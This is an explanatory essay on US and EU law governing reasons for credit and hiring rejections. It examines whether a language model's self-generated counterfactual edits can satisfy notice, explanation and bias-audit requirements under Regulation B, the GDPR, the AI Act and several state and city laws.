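Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It must notify her of the decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that the lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failing score.

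The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

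A counterfactual therefore gives more detail than the rule requires, because it includes a target, but it may leave out a principal reason.

One method that the commentary accepts for scoring systems shows the difference. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant has 60 points and needs 70:

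| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Time at current address | 25 | 21 | −4 |

Repayment history is clearly the main reason for the applicant's denial. But if a modest cut in her debts would add ten points, it could be the smallest edit that gets her approved. A notice based on that edit would cite her debts, on which she nearly matches successful applicants, and omit her repayment history. The commentary allows other methods only if they produce substantially similar results, so even a valid and minimal edit can fail this test.

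Regulation B classes any system that doesn't meet its statistical standard as "judgmental", which probably puts a general-purpose language model in the same category as a loan officer. The lender's stated reasons must then relate to facts that the person making the decision actually reviewed. This requirement is hard to apply to a model that receives the whole file and can't reliably report which parts mattered. A language model doesn't assign points to separate factors, but a lender could replace one fact at a time with a value typical of applicants who just passed and measure how much the model's score rises. That would imitate the accepted method, but the commentary doesn't address whether it would suffice for a language model.

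The duty also limits a lender's choice of explanations. If repeated paired tests show that a lender refused a loan because of the applicant's race, the lender has to give race as a reason in an accurate notice, which would mean admitting a violation. Citing only the applicant's debts would omit a principal reason, even if lower debts would also have secured the loan.

### A false reason and a misleading target

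Suppose Denise applies for a car loan. She has lived at her address for one year and pays $1,400 a month on existing debts. The lender's model rejects her, but would accept her if she paid $1,100 or less and nothing else changed. Her time at the address makes no difference to the decision.

When the lender asks for the smallest edit that would reverse the refusal, the model changes one year of residence to five. It still rejects the edited application in a fresh context, so the edit is invalid. Without that check, the lender would send Denise a notice that falsely cites length of residence and omits the real reason, and she might wait four years before reapplying with the same debts.

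Suppose the model instead cuts Denise's monthly debt payments to $200, and the edited application passes. The lender can truthfully cite excessive debts, and it doesn't have to give a figure. But if the lender shows Denise the edit, she will think she has to cut her payments by $1,200 a month when $300 would be enough. If the edit also raises her income, the lender might list income as a second reason without checking whether it mattered.

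An invalid edit can still change the right factor. If the model had cut the payments to $1,250, Denise would still have failed, even though her debts were the reason. A failed check means the change was either too small or irrelevant, and only further tests can show which. Most minimal edits failed in the 2025 experiments by Mayne and colleagues, so a lender can't assume that an untested edit is accurate enough for a notice.

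### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to have more specific guidance on this. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender using complex algorithms for credit decisions must give the specific reasons even if its model is too opaque to explain. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick a reason from the regulation's sample form that didn't reflect the actual basis for the decision.

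The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. This removed an explicit official warning, but lenders still may not give vague or inaccurate reasons. The circulars only interpreted the law, and the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which have no exception for complex models.

In 2026, the CFPB finalised its proposal to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives 21 July as the effective date and notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's interpretation. It also lists changes to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes, but no change to the notice of reasons.

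Federal law gives job applicants no general right to reasons for a rejection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require a notice when an employer rejects someone because of a report from a background-check company. A 2024 CFPB circular addressed algorithmic scores used in hiring, but the CFPB has since withdrawn it.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers hiring, lending and admissions alike. Under it, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about her that had legal or similarly significant effects. The main judgment on what she must receive is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

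The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment had rated her as too great a risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

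An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed much more: her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

The Court of Justice held that applicants have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court said a national court could find it sufficient to tell the applicant how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

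This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it is the strongest official support for counterfactual explanations in any of these laws. But the Court left the decision to the national court and did not hold that a counterfactual is always enough. In its press release, the Court similarly wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

The judgment also rules out careless use of self-generated counterfactuals. An invalid edit doesn't describe the principles the model applied. An edit that is far too large gives the applicant little idea of how much her data would have had to change. The explanation must also let her understand which of her data the system used, so an edit that adds three years of experience may be inadequate if the model also relied on her postcode.

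It is less clear how much else the company has to disclose. The Court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their views and contest the decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must therefore learn enough to recognise a possible violation of their rights. On that reading, an employer couldn't tell Denise only that she needed more experience if it knew that changing her surname would also have reversed the rejection. BEUC is a campaigning organisation and its paper isn't binding, but its conclusion follows fairly naturally from the purpose the Court identified.

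The Court held that if the score Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the result of its actual assessment, the company had to explain how it reached the actual result. By the same reasoning, a company whose self-audit produces a counterfactual that fails on a fresh run should have to explain the decision properly, not just repeat the failed edit.

The company also cannot refuse outright on the ground that its method is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. For a screening model, that information could include the prompt and test records. The judgment does not expressly require the company to let anyone re-run the model.

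The right depends on how much a person contributed to the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a model's hiring recommendation could be an automated decision if the employer nearly always follows it, but probably not if recruiters reassess each application themselves.

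### The AI Act and its postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and places extra duties on the companies involved. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include employment, education and credit assessment. Most screening models for jobs, university places or personal loans would therefore be high-risk.

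The main rules for these systems are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will require providers (the companies that develop these systems or put their names on them) to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

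The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio, a number of paired tests or a method for generating counterfactuals. Technical standards may supply some of this detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerned quality management. A provider could use self-generated edits in testing to find suspicious features, but those edits would not show that its data were free of bias.

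The 2026 amendment makes some bias testing easier. Under strict conditions, its new Article 4a lets providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) process sensitive data, such as race or religion, to detect bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, can't be used to detect the bias effectively. This is a reason to start with name-swap tests on invented applications, which don't need anyone's sensitive data.

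Article 86 of the Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*.

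A single edit could not provide all of this. If Denise learns that three more years of experience would have changed the model's recommendation, she still doesn't know whether a recruiter reviewed it or what else affected the outcome. The edit could be part of the explanation if the employer had tested it, but the employer would also have to describe how it used the model.

Article 86 could help applicants whose cases fall outside the GDPR because a person made the final decision, such as a recruiter who had consulted a model. BEUC notes that the article applies only where other European law doesn't already provide the same right. An applicant rejected without human involvement would therefore normally use the GDPR.

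It is harder to determine when Article 86 applies than when the high-risk rules do. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not expressly postpone that date. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. On this reading, Article 86 already applies.

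But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them don't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also excludes most systems in use before that date, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 yet, and perhaps won't owe one later if it leaves its system unchanged. Until a court settles the point, the GDPR gives applicants a firmer basis for requesting an explanation.

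### Who must test for bias

American state and city rules differ on whether anyone has to run an audit. The table shows the rules as of December 2026, with the AI Act for comparison.

| Law | Does it apply now? | Who must test? | What must the test measure? | Do the model's own edits count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | An independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race or ethnicity | No |
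| California's employment regulations | Yes | Nobody, but testing can serve as evidence | No set measure | Possibly, as limited evidence |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | From 1 January 2027 | Nobody | No required bias test | Only as part of an explanation |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Yes | Nobody | No required bias test | Only as a lead for further tests |
| European Union, AI Act | Main rules from 2 December 2027 | The provider | Possible bias in the system's data | Not on their own |

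### New York City's impact ratios

Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers can use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. A screening model that generates counterfactuals for its own decisions isn't an independent auditor, but an independent person could use those counterfactuals in additional tests.

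The required measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, it is

$$\text{impact ratio for group } g = \frac{\text{selection rate of group } g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so it would compare Black women with white men. It doesn't have to cover age, so if the tool penalized Denise for being 56, the audit could miss it.

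An audit based on the median score can also miss a gap that matters to the employer. Suppose 500 men and 500 women receive scores, and 265 men and 235 women score above the median. Those rates are 53% and 47%, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.89. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, 35 of them men, the interview rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

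Auditors normally use historical data from real applicants. If there isn't enough for a statistically significant audit, they can use other test data, which could include invented applications. Self-generated counterfactuals are unsuitable for this because the model writes them to be accepted. In the earlier example, 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants passed. Replacing every rejected application with an edited version that the model accepted 97% of the time would raise both rates to about 98% and the ratio to almost 1, even though the model would still reject the original applications at different rates.

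The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a poor result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Enforcement has also been weak. The city found one possible violation among 32 companies, but state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17.

### California

California's employment regulations make anti-bias testing relevant evidence in discrimination cases but don't require employers to do it. Employers must keep relevant records, including data from automated decision systems, for at least four years.

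An employer can present a self-audit as evidence of its efforts, but its record would be much stronger if it followed up with paired tests and corrected the problems it found. The retention rule could help someone in Denise's position check that record later, but it doesn't clearly require the employer to keep a working copy of the model.

Separate California privacy regulations will give people further rights from 1 January 2027. They apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy law that use automated systems to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and education. If a person asks, the business will have to explain the system's logic and how it used the output in a decision about them. A tested edit could illustrate the logic, but would not cover everything the business has to disclose.

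### Colorado

Colorado passed a much more demanding law in 2024, which would have required organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its impact every year and manage the risk of discrimination. Legislators delayed the law until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027.

The replacement drops the general duty to carry out annual impact assessments. It focuses on telling people when an automated system materially influences an important decision and explaining the system's role after an unfavourable outcome. Applicants can also ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected and, in many cases, for a person to review the decision.

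A counterfactual could make such an explanation more useful. If Denise learns that the model would have accepted her with eleven years of experience, she can check whether it misread her résumé and recorded eight years. But a counterfactual alone doesn't describe the model's role in the employer's decision, and an invalid one could lead her to correct or contest the wrong fact.

### Illinois

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that has a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to notify people when they use AI for these purposes. It doesn't require a bias audit or an explanation of an individual rejection.

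The law expressly forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups, and a self-audit could help detect such use. If the model's counterfactual changes only Denise's ZIP code and the edited application reliably passes, the employer knows that the ZIP code affected the decision. It should then find out whether the code stands in for race. The prohibition applies even if the model's counterfactuals never change the ZIP code, so the employer should test the effect of ZIP codes regardless.

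Under an older Illinois law, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide who gets an in-person interview must collect data on applicants' race and ethnicity and report it to the state each year. The report covers who advanced, who didn't and who was hired. Because it must describe actual outcomes, a model's account of how an applicant could have passed would not meet the requirement.
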